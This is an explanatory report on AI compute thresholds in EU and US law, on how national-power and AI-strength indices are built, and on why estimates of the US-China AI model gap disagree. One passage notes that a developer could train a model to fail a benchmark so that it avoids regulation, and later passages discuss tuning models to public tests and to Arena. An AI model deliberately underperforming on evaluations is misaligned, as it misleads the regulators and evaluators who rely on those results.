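On the best guess, the training compute needed for the same capability would fall in two years from the EU's threshold for systemic risk to 10^23 FLOP, which, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, is where the EU starts treating a model as general-purpose. But the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 625, and according to the Epoch AI post, the best guess might change from one day to the next.

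The estimates are so uncertain partly because few developers publish their training compute, and partly because the statistics depend on doubtful assumptions. One earlier calculation assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic showed that dropping this assumption could cut the estimated rate of progress to as little as a ninth. The estimate also depends on which developers one measures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly developers match a capability level that somebody has already reached, which they can do by copying published methods or distilling the leader's model. Its figure is probably the better one for a regulator worried about imitators, though it depends on subjective weights for different capability levels.

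The gains also may not come from a steady stream of new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained old and new designs at small scale and attributed 72% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the switch from an older type of network called the LSTM to the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage grew with training compute, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, all the improvements together come to about 2.2-fold a year, but this figure also needs caution because the largest experiments used only 10^18. Epoch AI thinks much of the remaining progress came from better training data.

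Effective compute, which adjusts for more efficient training methods, is a better proxy for capability than raw compute, but it lacks raw compute's main advantage of being easy to verify. Estimating how much a new method helps requires comparing the capabilities of finished models, so any flaw in the benchmarks, such as contamination, carries over into the estimate. Regulators can check a FLOP count against a developer's hardware records, but they would have to argue with the developer about its efficiency gain.

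### The thresholds in law

The EU has written the most law around its compute threshold. Under *Article 51*, published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

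The presumption can be overridden in either direction. *Article 52*, also on the European Commission's site, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the line or clearly will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument has to rest on what the model can do. If the Commission isn't convinced, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive here.

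The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but the consolidated text of that date still has the 10^25 figure. A week later the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can now inspect models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

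California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The statute doesn't let officials add a capable model that falls below the threshold, but it requires a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

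New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also with a threshold of 10^26 operations, plus a minimum compute cost of $100 million. That version also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

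The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that size and to share their safety test results. The order's rescission on 20 January 2025, noted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), ended those duties before the two states acted. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

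### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend these thresholds on the grounds that regulators need an easy way to find the few models worth a closer look. Compute is a single number that developers can calculate from a training plan, so a government can ask for strong security against theft before the model exists. Cloud companies can check the number from their own records without seeing the code or data. Training cost also rises with compute. By their estimate, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024 and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so the thresholds spare most universities and small firms.

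They also consider a compute limit hard to evade. A developer can stay below a benchmark limit by training its model to fail that benchmark, with little loss of other capabilities. To stay below a compute limit, it would have to use a smaller training run, which produces a weaker model for a given method.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected that the link between compute and risk is too loose and changes too quickly for law. Heim and Koessler largely accept that the link is loose, but reply that a first filter can be crude as long as little depends on it. In their scheme, exceeding the compute threshold leads to notification, testing and a few precautions, and the test results determine which safeguards the developer must keep. The EU already uses a similar filter for online platforms. Those with at least 45 million monthly users must assess their systemic risks, regardless of their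 content.

This answer works well for harmless models above the compute threshold, whose developers lose some time and money. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is required to examine them. Heim and Koessler point to other rules that apply regardless of compute, and in the EU the Commission can designate such a model, but only after somebody has noticed what it can do.

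Their argument about evasion has also become weaker. It holds for a given training method, but a developer can choose to switch to distillation. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of countable compute rewards designs that comply with its wording while leaving some compute uncounted. They suggest that regulators ask for both the parameter-based and the hardware-based figure, and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. The second check could expose hidden training runs, but it would also flag developers who have found a better method.

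CERRE (2025), a think tank on European regulation, objects that a threshold based on a single measure departs from the AI Act's original principle of technological neutrality, under which the rules depend on what a system is for. The rebuttal and designation procedures weaken this objection, since both require the regulator to examine the model itself, but they also take up time that the threshold was supposed to save.

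A more serious danger to the whole approach is that developers might stop enlarging their base models and improve them only through later training that uses little compute. Erben and colleagues concede that this would make compute thresholds useless, but they saw no sign of it in 2025. GPT-5 was a step in that direction, though Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary. Epoch's November 2026 figures show fivefold yearly growth, which suggests that the largest training runs are still getting larger.

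### How many models does the line catch?

When EU lawmakers set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in 2023, few models had reached it. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a run that matches the largest today will be only a twenty-fifth the size of the largest in two years. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has also risen by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fall to match, a run that cost $7 million would cost about $3 million two years later.

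Forecasts of how many models will exceed the threshold vary widely. For August 2025 to August 2026, Erben and colleagues projected a total of anywhere from 25 to hundreds of models above 10^25 FLOP. Writing in April 2026 in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety measures. That figure gives a rough idea of the regulator's workload but not the number of models, because one company may have several above the threshold or none.

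Strong models keep appearing below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that open models that run on a personal computer will make the best models' capabilities widely available within a year. Such models are small, and one with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than three times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

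Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany want a higher threshold to relieve their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, also supports a revision. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. However, because methods have improved, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can do more than the models that worried lawmakers in 2023, and a higher threshold would exempt it. Erben and colleagues answer that society also adapts, partly by using AI for defence, so the same capability may be less dangerous a few years later, but they offer no measurement of how fast this happens.

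Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to pick out the leading models, it has to rise with their training compute, about fivefold a year. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of capability has to fall as methods improve, perhaps tenfold a year. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would be 2.5 × 10^26 in the first case and 10^23 in the second. The AI Act fits the first purpose better, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. But it also lists algorithmic improvements among the developments that might require an update, and these are usually a reason to lower the threshold.

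## How is a country's power or AI strength turned into one number?

Political scientists began measuring national power with a single number decades before anyone ranked countries by AI. The best-known index is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which J. David Singer created in 1963 for the Correlates of War project, a research effort to explain wars with data. Today's AI country rankings are built in much the same way, by choosing some indicators, putting them on a common scale and averaging them. Most of the complaints about CINC therefore apply to them too.

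### CINC: six shares and an average

CINC combines a state's total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and number of military personnel. For each year, researchers add up an indicator across all states and work out each state's share of the total. The score is the plain average of the six shares:

CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel + energy + military spending + military personnel) / 6

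The current dataset, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022, so researchers can compare its figures with what German leaders believed about their rivals before 1914.

The shares in the following example are round numbers chosen to resemble those of China and the United States in 2007, not values from the dataset.

| Share of world total | Country X (like China) | Country Y (like the United States) |
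|---|---|---|
| Population | 20% | 5% |
| Urban population | 28% | 8% |
| Iron and steel | 36% | 7% |
| Energy | 18% | 18% |
| Military spending | 4% | 40% |
| Military personnel | 12% | 7% |
| **Average** | **19.7%** | **14.2%** |

In 2007, China scored 0.199 and the United States scored 0.142. China led because of its population and steel. The index counts city dwellers twice, in both total population and urban population. Without urban population and steel, the United States would have led by 0.175 to 0.135.

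*Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) reports the usual defence of equal weights, which is that other weights make no meaningful difference. That may be true of the general pattern across many states, but not necessarily of a close contest at the top. In the example, counting military spending twice puts Y ahead, by 17.9% to 17.4%.

China overtook the United States on CINC in 1995, a ranking that Fisunoglu and colleagues say few people would agree with. The United States has far more aircraft carriers, advanced combat aircraft and nuclear submarines than China, and according to Kitchen it has more military aircraft than the next five countries combined. CINC reflects this equipment only through military spending. It counts a conscript the same as a carrier pilot, and steel for blocks of flats the same as steel for warships.

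CINC also greatly overstated the strength of the Soviet Union before its collapse. Fisunoglu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the huge share of resources the Soviet government gave to the military. An index that counts military spending and troop numbers as strength will give a high score to a country that is exhausting its economy to fund its military.

Because CINC uses shares, a state's score can change when nothing about that state has changed. When a colony becomes independent, its people and steelworks enter the world total, and every other state's share falls a little. Errors can also have large effects. Correlates of War once recorded Russia's military personnel in 2000 as 15.2 million when the correct figure was 1.004 million. Correcting this one value, out of about 72,000, lowered Russia's score for that year from 0.11 to 0.05.

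Kitchen describes CINC as a theoretical device for studying how major powers balanced against each other over long periods. Singer's project didn't design it to rank today's powers, but Kitchen says foreign-policy analysts later misread it as a measure of a state's overall ability to impose its will. All six indicators go back to 1816, which helps a great deal with the original purpose.

### Rival measures of national power

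The simplest alternative is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. In 1958 the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed a similar measure, gross national product, arguing that money can buy whatever a government needs, including weapons. GDP estimates go back 2,000 years, further than CINC. Measured by GDP, the Soviet Union never came close to the United States. But GDP includes the food and shelter that keep the population alive, which a government can't divert to building warships.

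Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, argues that one should measure net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities. A large, poor population produces a lot in total but also consumes most of it. Since nobody keeps accounts of a country's net resources going back two centuries, he uses a rough substitute:

power = GDP × GDP per head = GDP² / population

In 2023, the United States had a GDP of about $28 trillion and about 340 million people, or about $82,000 per person. China had about $18 trillion and 1.4 billion people, or about $13,000 per person. Multiplying GDP by GDP per person gives the United States a score about ten times China's. These figures convert China's GDP at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, China's GDP was about $35 trillion, and the American score is about 2.6 times China's.

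Beckley's formula corrects CINC's bias towards populous countries, but the size of the correction is arbitrary. If a country with 100 million people and a GDP of $10 trillion absorbs a neighbour with another 100 million people and a GDP of $1 trillion, its score falls by about 40%, although it still has everything it had before. The neighbour's people may well use more resources than they contribute, but the 40% comes from the formula, and nobody has measured the actual burden. The formula also leaves out weapons and whether a rich country is willing to pay for them.

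Surplus domestic product, which three other political scientists proposed in 2020, directly subtracts $3 a day per inhabitant from GDP. This removes almost three quarters of GDP for a country with $1,500 per person, but little more than 1% for the United States. Fisunoglu and colleagues doubt that poverty limits countries this much, because North Vietnam mobilised its people effectively despite being far poorer than South Vietnam. The same objection applies to Beckley's formula.

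They prefer to multiply GDP by an index of political capacity between 0 and 1. It depends on how close a government comes to raising the most tax it feasibly could, and on its people's life expectancy. The choice of measure makes a large difference to when China caught up with the United States:

| Measure | When China drew level |
|---|---|
| CINC | 1995 |
| GDP at purchasing power parity | about 2015 |
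| Surplus domestic product | about the same time as GDP |
| GDP × political capacity | approaching parity around 2019 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | not yet |
| GDP × GDP per head | not yet |

Fisunoglu and colleagues conclude that GDP weighted by political capacity is the most accurate measure of a country's power. Their main evidence is that its curves look right: the Soviet Union stays well behind the United States, which is the only superpower after 1991, and China rises after 2000. Most experts would give the same account, so this check uses expert belief as the standard for judging the index. Kitchen calls this kind of check a "smell test". An index that has passed it can't serve as independent evidence that the experts are right. One of the four authors, Jacek Kugler, helped develop earlier versions of the measure they recommend.

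Souva (2023), in *Material military power*, leaves the economy mostly aside and counts weapons. His measure covers 1865 to 2019 and combines major naval, air and land weapons with nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. In outline,

material military power = *w*₁ × naval weapons + *w*₂ × air weapons + *w*₃ × land weapons + *w*₄ × nuclear weapons and missiles

where the *w*s stand for whatever weight each kind of weapon receives. Souva's complaint about older measures is that they capture latent power, the resources a state could turn into military strength, and register major weapons only indirectly. His measure should therefore suit questions about a war that starts tomorrow.

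A count of weapons is less suited to a long war between industrial countries. In 1939 the United States had a small army and the world's largest economy. A count of its weapons would have shown much about its strength that year but little about its strength in 1944. Whoever builds the measure also has to decide how many tanks are worth one submarine, and the counts can be wrong. Crisher and Souva (2026) have released a second version of their data on naval power that corrects errors in the 2014 version, but it came too late for the 2023 measure to use.

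### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Rankings of countries by AI strength combine many more measures. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford University's ranking, which scores 36 countries on 42 indicators. The indicators fall into eight groups, called pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure.

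They chose indicators that are specific to AI, come from reliable sources and cover many countries over several years. This last condition excluded some of the most relevant indicators. For example, they wanted to include the percentage of businesses that use AI, but the surveys covered too few countries. The remaining indicators include private investment, notable AI models and supercomputers, but also internet speed, the number of AI degree programmes taught in English, the number of AI laws passed, and how much people talk about AI on social media.

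Dollars, patents and megabits can't be averaged directly, so the Stanford team first rescales every indicator to run from 0 to 100. This is called min-max normalisation:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

It then takes a weighted average of the indicators within each pillar and a weighted average of the pillars.

The rescaling method has a large effect on scores when one country is far ahead. In 2023, private investment in AI was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. If the lowest figure was $10 million, China scores about 12 out of 100, and every country with less investment scores lower still. Taking logarithms first, which is common with data this lopsided, would give China about 76. Both methods rank the countries in the same order on this indicator, but China's investment adds much more to its total score when logarithms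 are used.

A country's score also depends on the leading country's figure. If American investment doubled and China's stayed the same, China's score on this indicator would fall to about 6.

When a country has no figure for an indicator, the Stanford team fills in the median of all countries. A country whose real figure would score below the median gets a higher score by not reporting it. The team says the method limits bias and keeps the data as complete as possible. It suggests that a future version could let users test how other ways of filling the gaps would change the ranking.

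To set the weights, four senior members of the team each rated the importance of every pillar and indicator from 0 to 10, and the team took the medians. They considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them lower ratings because the data cover some countries poorly. A low weight can therefore mean that a pillar or indicator matters little or that the team couldn't measure it well. The research and development pillar has 13 indicators, while the diversity pillar has one, a measure of how evenly AI talent is spread between men and women. If all pillars had equal weight, and all indicators within a pillar did too, that one indicator would count 13 times as much as a research and development indicator such as the number of notable AI models.

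For 2023, the United States came first with 70.06 points, followed by China with 40.17, the United Kingdom with 27.21 and India with 25.54. The United States led China by about 30 points, while only about 9 points separated the United Kingdom from Singapore in tenth place. Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in the weights can move countries in this narrow range by several places. The American lead is much less sensitive to the weights, at least among rankings built from these indicators.

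The tool can also calculate scores per head, which puts Luxembourg first, Singapore second and the United States third. Even the standard ranking partly adjusts for size, because half of the ten indicators in the economy pillar are rates, such as the share of job advertisements that list AI skills. As a result, Luxembourg scored 26.25 on Stanford's separate index of economic competitiveness, almost level with China at 27.09.

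*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) added data for 2024 and used fewer indicators. Aigazine reported scores of 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India, which had passed the United Kingdom. China's drop of about 3 points doesn't show that its AI sector shrank, because the indicators had changed and the scores depend on the distance to the leader. Stanford HAI says the next update is due by the end of 2026.

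Stanford defines vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country, which is different from what the country could do with AI. A government could raise its vibrancy score by passing AI laws or mentioning AI more often in parliament, but neither would help it train a better model. It is easy to confuse the two, as Al Majalla's *The global AI race heats up* does when it presents Stanford's tool as an assessment of competitiveness.

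### The Global AI Index

The other widely quoted ranking is the Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media started and *The Observer* now publishes. The 2025 edition is the sixth, according to Comland's *Global AI Index 2025*. Taiwan News reports that it covers 93 countries and uses 108 indicators from 24 public and private sources. The indicators are grouped into three pillars with seven parts: implementation (talent, infrastructure and operating environment), innovation (research and development) and investment (commercial ecosystem and government strategy).

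The top ten were the United States, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France, Israel, Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. The United States also led in talent, infrastructure and the commercial ecosystem, as Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place* reports.

Stanford publishes separate standard and per-head rankings, while the Global AI Index combines the two ideas. According to Security Informed's announcement of the 2024 edition, some indicators measure scale, a country's total AI capacity, and others measure intensity, its capacity relative to its population and economy. This mix probably explains most of Singapore's third place in the index. On Stanford's figures for 2023, Singapore was tenth in the standard ranking and second per head, so a mixture would put it somewhere in between.

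The rankings disagree even more about India. Stanford's 2025 release ranks it third in the world, while the Global AI Index ranks it below Taiwan, which came 16th. India has very many programmers and researchers, but this helps its rank much less when an index divides by population. A company looking for a place to hire thousands of engineers would care about the total, while a minister who wants to know how far AI has spread through the economy would care more about the per-person figure.

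Stanford uses only public data and lets visitors change the weights with sliders, so a sceptic can test the result. The Global AI Index is harder to recalculate in full because some of its data comes from private sources.

### How weights and scales decide the winner

The effect of the weights is easy to follow with three indicators. Country A has the most computing power, and country B publishes the most papers and has more talent.

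| | Compute | Talent | Papers | Weights 60/20/20 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | **0.74** | 0.57 |
| Country B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.52 | **0.67** |

Country A scores higher if compute counts for 60% of the index, and country B scores higher if compute, talent and papers count equally. If talent and papers split the remaining weight equally, the two countries tie when compute counts for about 42%.

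Rescaling can have the same effect as new weights, but anyone who checks only the published weights would miss it. Suppose the smallest country has 1/400 of A's compute. On a logarithmic scale, B's compute score then rises from 0.3 to 0.8, while A's stays at 1.0. With weights of 60/20/20, B now wins by 0.82 to 0.74.

Equal weights are also a choice, even though they look neutral. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index is a simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital, technological innovation and legal frameworks. A country's laws count as much as its innovation. That may be sensible for an index of how smoothly a country can adopt AI, but it would be strange in an index of who can build the best models.

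What an index sets out to measure can affect its ranking more than the weights it uses. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece, ranks countries by the strength of the AI economy they are building, including the use of AI in factories, ports, mines and hospitals. China comes first with 96.0 points, followed by South Korea and Sweden, and the United States is tenth. This is one commentator's ranking and deserves less trust than the larger indices, but the commentator is right that a country can lead in AI models and trail in using them.

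### Can different kinds of power be added up?

Kitchen thinks that a single figure for national power makes little or no sense, however its components are weighted. In his view, adding up different resources would be reasonable only if they were easy to convert into one another, as money is into most goods, or if one issue dominated world politics, so that analysts could weight each resource by how much it helped with that issue. He argues that neither condition holds, because a navy can't be converted into diplomatic skill and states want many different things from one another.

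The same resource can also have different effects. Kitchen compares resources to a bottle of whisky, whose effect depends on the drinker and the company. A country's control over payment systems, for example, may force one government to give in but lead another to build its own system.

Kitchen therefore wants analysts to assess power domain by domain, where a domain is the aspect of another state's behaviour that a government wants to affect. For each domain, they should work out how a resource leads to an effect and which matters most among rank, the size of the gap and the distance from the leader. They should also look for chokepoints, and only then choose statistics. War games and similar exercises can then test whether an apparent advantage would give a government any leverage.

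For AI, this would mean separate assessments for different decisions. An official who asks whether a rival could train a leading model despite export controls needs to know about the rival's chips, electricity and engineers, and can ignore its English-language degree programmes. Adoption matters more for the use of AI in factories, and a country may do well there with models downloaded from abroad. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, partly takes this approach. Its framework for AI competitiveness includes a separate set of indicators for countries' ability to influence global AI standards.

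Kitchen also fears that governments will treat a higher ranking as the aim of policy, much as US defense secretary Robert McNamara used counts of enemy dead as a key measure of progress during the Vietnam War. Fattorini and colleagues give this fear some support when they tell countries that active policies can improve their standing.

Researchers who study war have a good reason to defend a single number. Some theories hold that a balance of power keeps the peace, and others that war becomes more likely when a challenger becomes as powerful as the leading state. Fisunoglu and colleagues point out that nobody can test either kind of theory without a way to measure when two states are equally powerful. Separate descriptions of each country's navy, banks and diplomacy would not provide one. They also dispute that resources are so hard to convert, since supporters of GDP as a measure of power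 argue that governments can move money from civilian to military uses when they feel threatened.

Kitchen concedes that aggregate power is a useful starting point for building theories, so the two sides disagree less than they first seem to. His criticism still matters for research because the choice of index can decide the result. A scholar looking for signs of danger around the time China drew level with the United States would study the mid-1990s if using CINC, but the mid-2010s if using GDP at purchasing power parity. A finding that appears with only one of these measures is weak evidence for any theory.

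Kitchen has the better case for policy, but assessing power domain by domain still requires weights. He accepts combining indicators within a domain if they are similar enough, and thinks this works best in economics, finance and technology, where most things have a price. Military indicators are harder to combine, as Souva's mix of ships, tanks and missiles shows. Governments also have to divide one budget between submarines, chip factories and universities. Without an index, ministers still weigh these against each other, but by judgement, so outsiders can't recalculate the result with different weights.

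## Why do measures of the US-China AI gap disagree?

Stanford HAI found that the best American AI model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". In May, CAISI put a newer Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier. Both organisations calculated correctly, but they compared different models on different tests, and Stanford HAI reported the gap as a percentage while CAISI reported it in months.

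Some figures also lose their context as they spread. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly level with top American models that were then about two months old. CAISI drew that comparison from the benchmark scores DeepSeek published. DeepSeek itself estimates in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that V4 Pro trails the leaders by three to six months in reasoning.

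The 3% gap that Mint reported in October comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, which compared two scores on one benchmark, LiveBench. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites a lag estimated by Epoch AI and two recent scores on the Intelligence Index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with an American model of similar overall capabilities, and the lag is the time between their release dates. The last row of the table, from Epoch AI's study of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, compares two data centres.

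| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best models of each country on the ECI | 7 months on average |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Claude Opus 4.6 (1503) and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1464) on Arena | 39 points, or "2.7%" |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, on CAISI's tests | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI, from DeepSeek's results | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, on DeepSeek's choice of tests | about 2 months |
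| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (81.1) and an Anthropic model (83.4) on LiveBench | 2.3 points, or 3% |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI, in Ahmed | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Intelligence Index, in Ahmed | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (47) | 18 points |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI | Computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site and SpaceX's Colossus 2 | Horinger has about 7% |

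### Points, percentages and months

Stanford HAI's 2.7% is the 39-point gap divided by the lower rating, 1464. But percentages mean as little on the Arena scale as on the ECI, because its zero is arbitrary too. If Arena subtracted 1000 from every rating, the gap would become 39 / 464, or 8.4%. The 39 points do have a meaning, which comes from the formula for the leader's chance of winning a vote:

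1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

Voters should therefore prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons that have a winner.

On CAISI's scale, every 400 points also means a tenfold difference in odds, but these are the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 Pro scores 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). Dividing the gap by the lower score, as Stanford HAI did, would give 58%, which is as meaningless as the 2.7%.

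The gap between two models' test scores depends on how hard the test is. With fourteen times V4 Pro's odds of success, GPT-5.5 should solve about 61% of tasks on which V4 Pro has a 10% chance, a lead of 51 percentage points. Where V4 Pro has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 should reach about 99%, a lead of 9 points. LiveBench's leaders already score above 80, which leaves little room for a large gap. The 3% gap also looks bigger when measured by the points each model missed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash missed 18.9 and the Anthropic model 16.6, so DeepSeek's model missed 14% more.

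Measuring the gap as a time lag avoids the problem of an index's arbitrary zero, because the lag depends only on when the leader passed the follower's present level. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one ECI point as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025.

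The lag also depends on how fast the leader has been improving. Suppose the leader gains 14 ECI points a year, the pace that Epoch AI found for the best models since September 2024. A follower 7 points behind has a lag of six months. If both then doubled their pace and the lag stayed at six months, the follower would be 14 points behind. Newspapers could correctly report either that the gap had doubled or that it hadn't changed, depending on whether they measured it in points or months.

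A gap in points does not convert reliably into a gap in months. Epoch AI found that after January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average 8 points and four months behind closed models. At their long-run trend of 14 points a year, the leading closed models would take about seven months to gain 8 points, so they must have been improving faster than that trend or in large jumps.

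The estimated lag also depends on whether one compares existing models or forecasts when Chinese models will match a particular American one. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated an ECI score for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. The score fell between those of two American models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months older. Trend lines through each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months. But the trend suggested that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, until March 2027, a lag of 11 months. A government preparing for a rival to have such a model needs the forward-looking figure, though it is less certain because it is a forecast.

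The individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives GLM-5.2 an ECI of 152.7, with a 90% interval from 149.0 to 159.7. At 14 points a year, that interval spans about nine months of progress, so for a single model, the difference between published lags of five and seven months is well within the uncertainty.

### Public tests and private ones

CAISI ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model scored within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of them and was 33 to 39 points behind on the other three. The table shows three benchmarks from each group.

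| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in public software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, private | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
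| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

GPT-5.5 has about as much room to improve on SWE-Bench Verified as on ARC-AGI-2, but it leads V4 Pro by 7 points on the first and 33 on the second, so saturation doesn't explain this contrast. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 Pro to well-known tests, or some of their questions may have leaked into its training data. GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern. In CAISI's July results, it and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 91% on GPQA-Diamond, but on PortBench it scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Keeping test questions secret probably explains only part of the contrast, since CTF-Archive-Diamond is public. V4 Pro may also be worse at hacking than at science questions.

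Chinese developers' own reports make their models look better. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks concerned vision or agents, and that none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports that its model scored 74.2% on a coding benchmark, compared with 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

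The clearest case of the gap changing with the tests came in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Tests with private questions or answers now made up 60% of the index, a majority for the first time. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, although Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights. Artificial Analysis also removed some questions that had become too easy, so harder tests may account for part of the change.

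DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed the leader by 3% on LiveBench. In November an updated version trailed by 20%, calculated the same way, on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports that it scored 58.95, against 73.62 for the leader, Gemini 4 Argon. SuperCLUE covers programming by agents, mathematical reasoning, very long texts, instruction following and hallucination.

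Arena has no fixed questions to leak, but its general ratings barely separate old models from new ones. In the last week of November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 1503, the rating it had in March, and Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 1502. If voters can't distinguish Anthropic's models of February and November, a small gap in their votes is weak evidence that Chinese companies have caught up. The gap between American and Chinese models was again 39 points, this time between Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3. On Arena's ranking for front-end web development it was 70 points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 60% of votes.

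Stanford HAI itself warns that Arena ratings may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. It cites research arguing that developers can privately test several variants of a model, and that training on Arena-style conversations improves results on tests derived from Arena.

### The dispute over CAISI's tests

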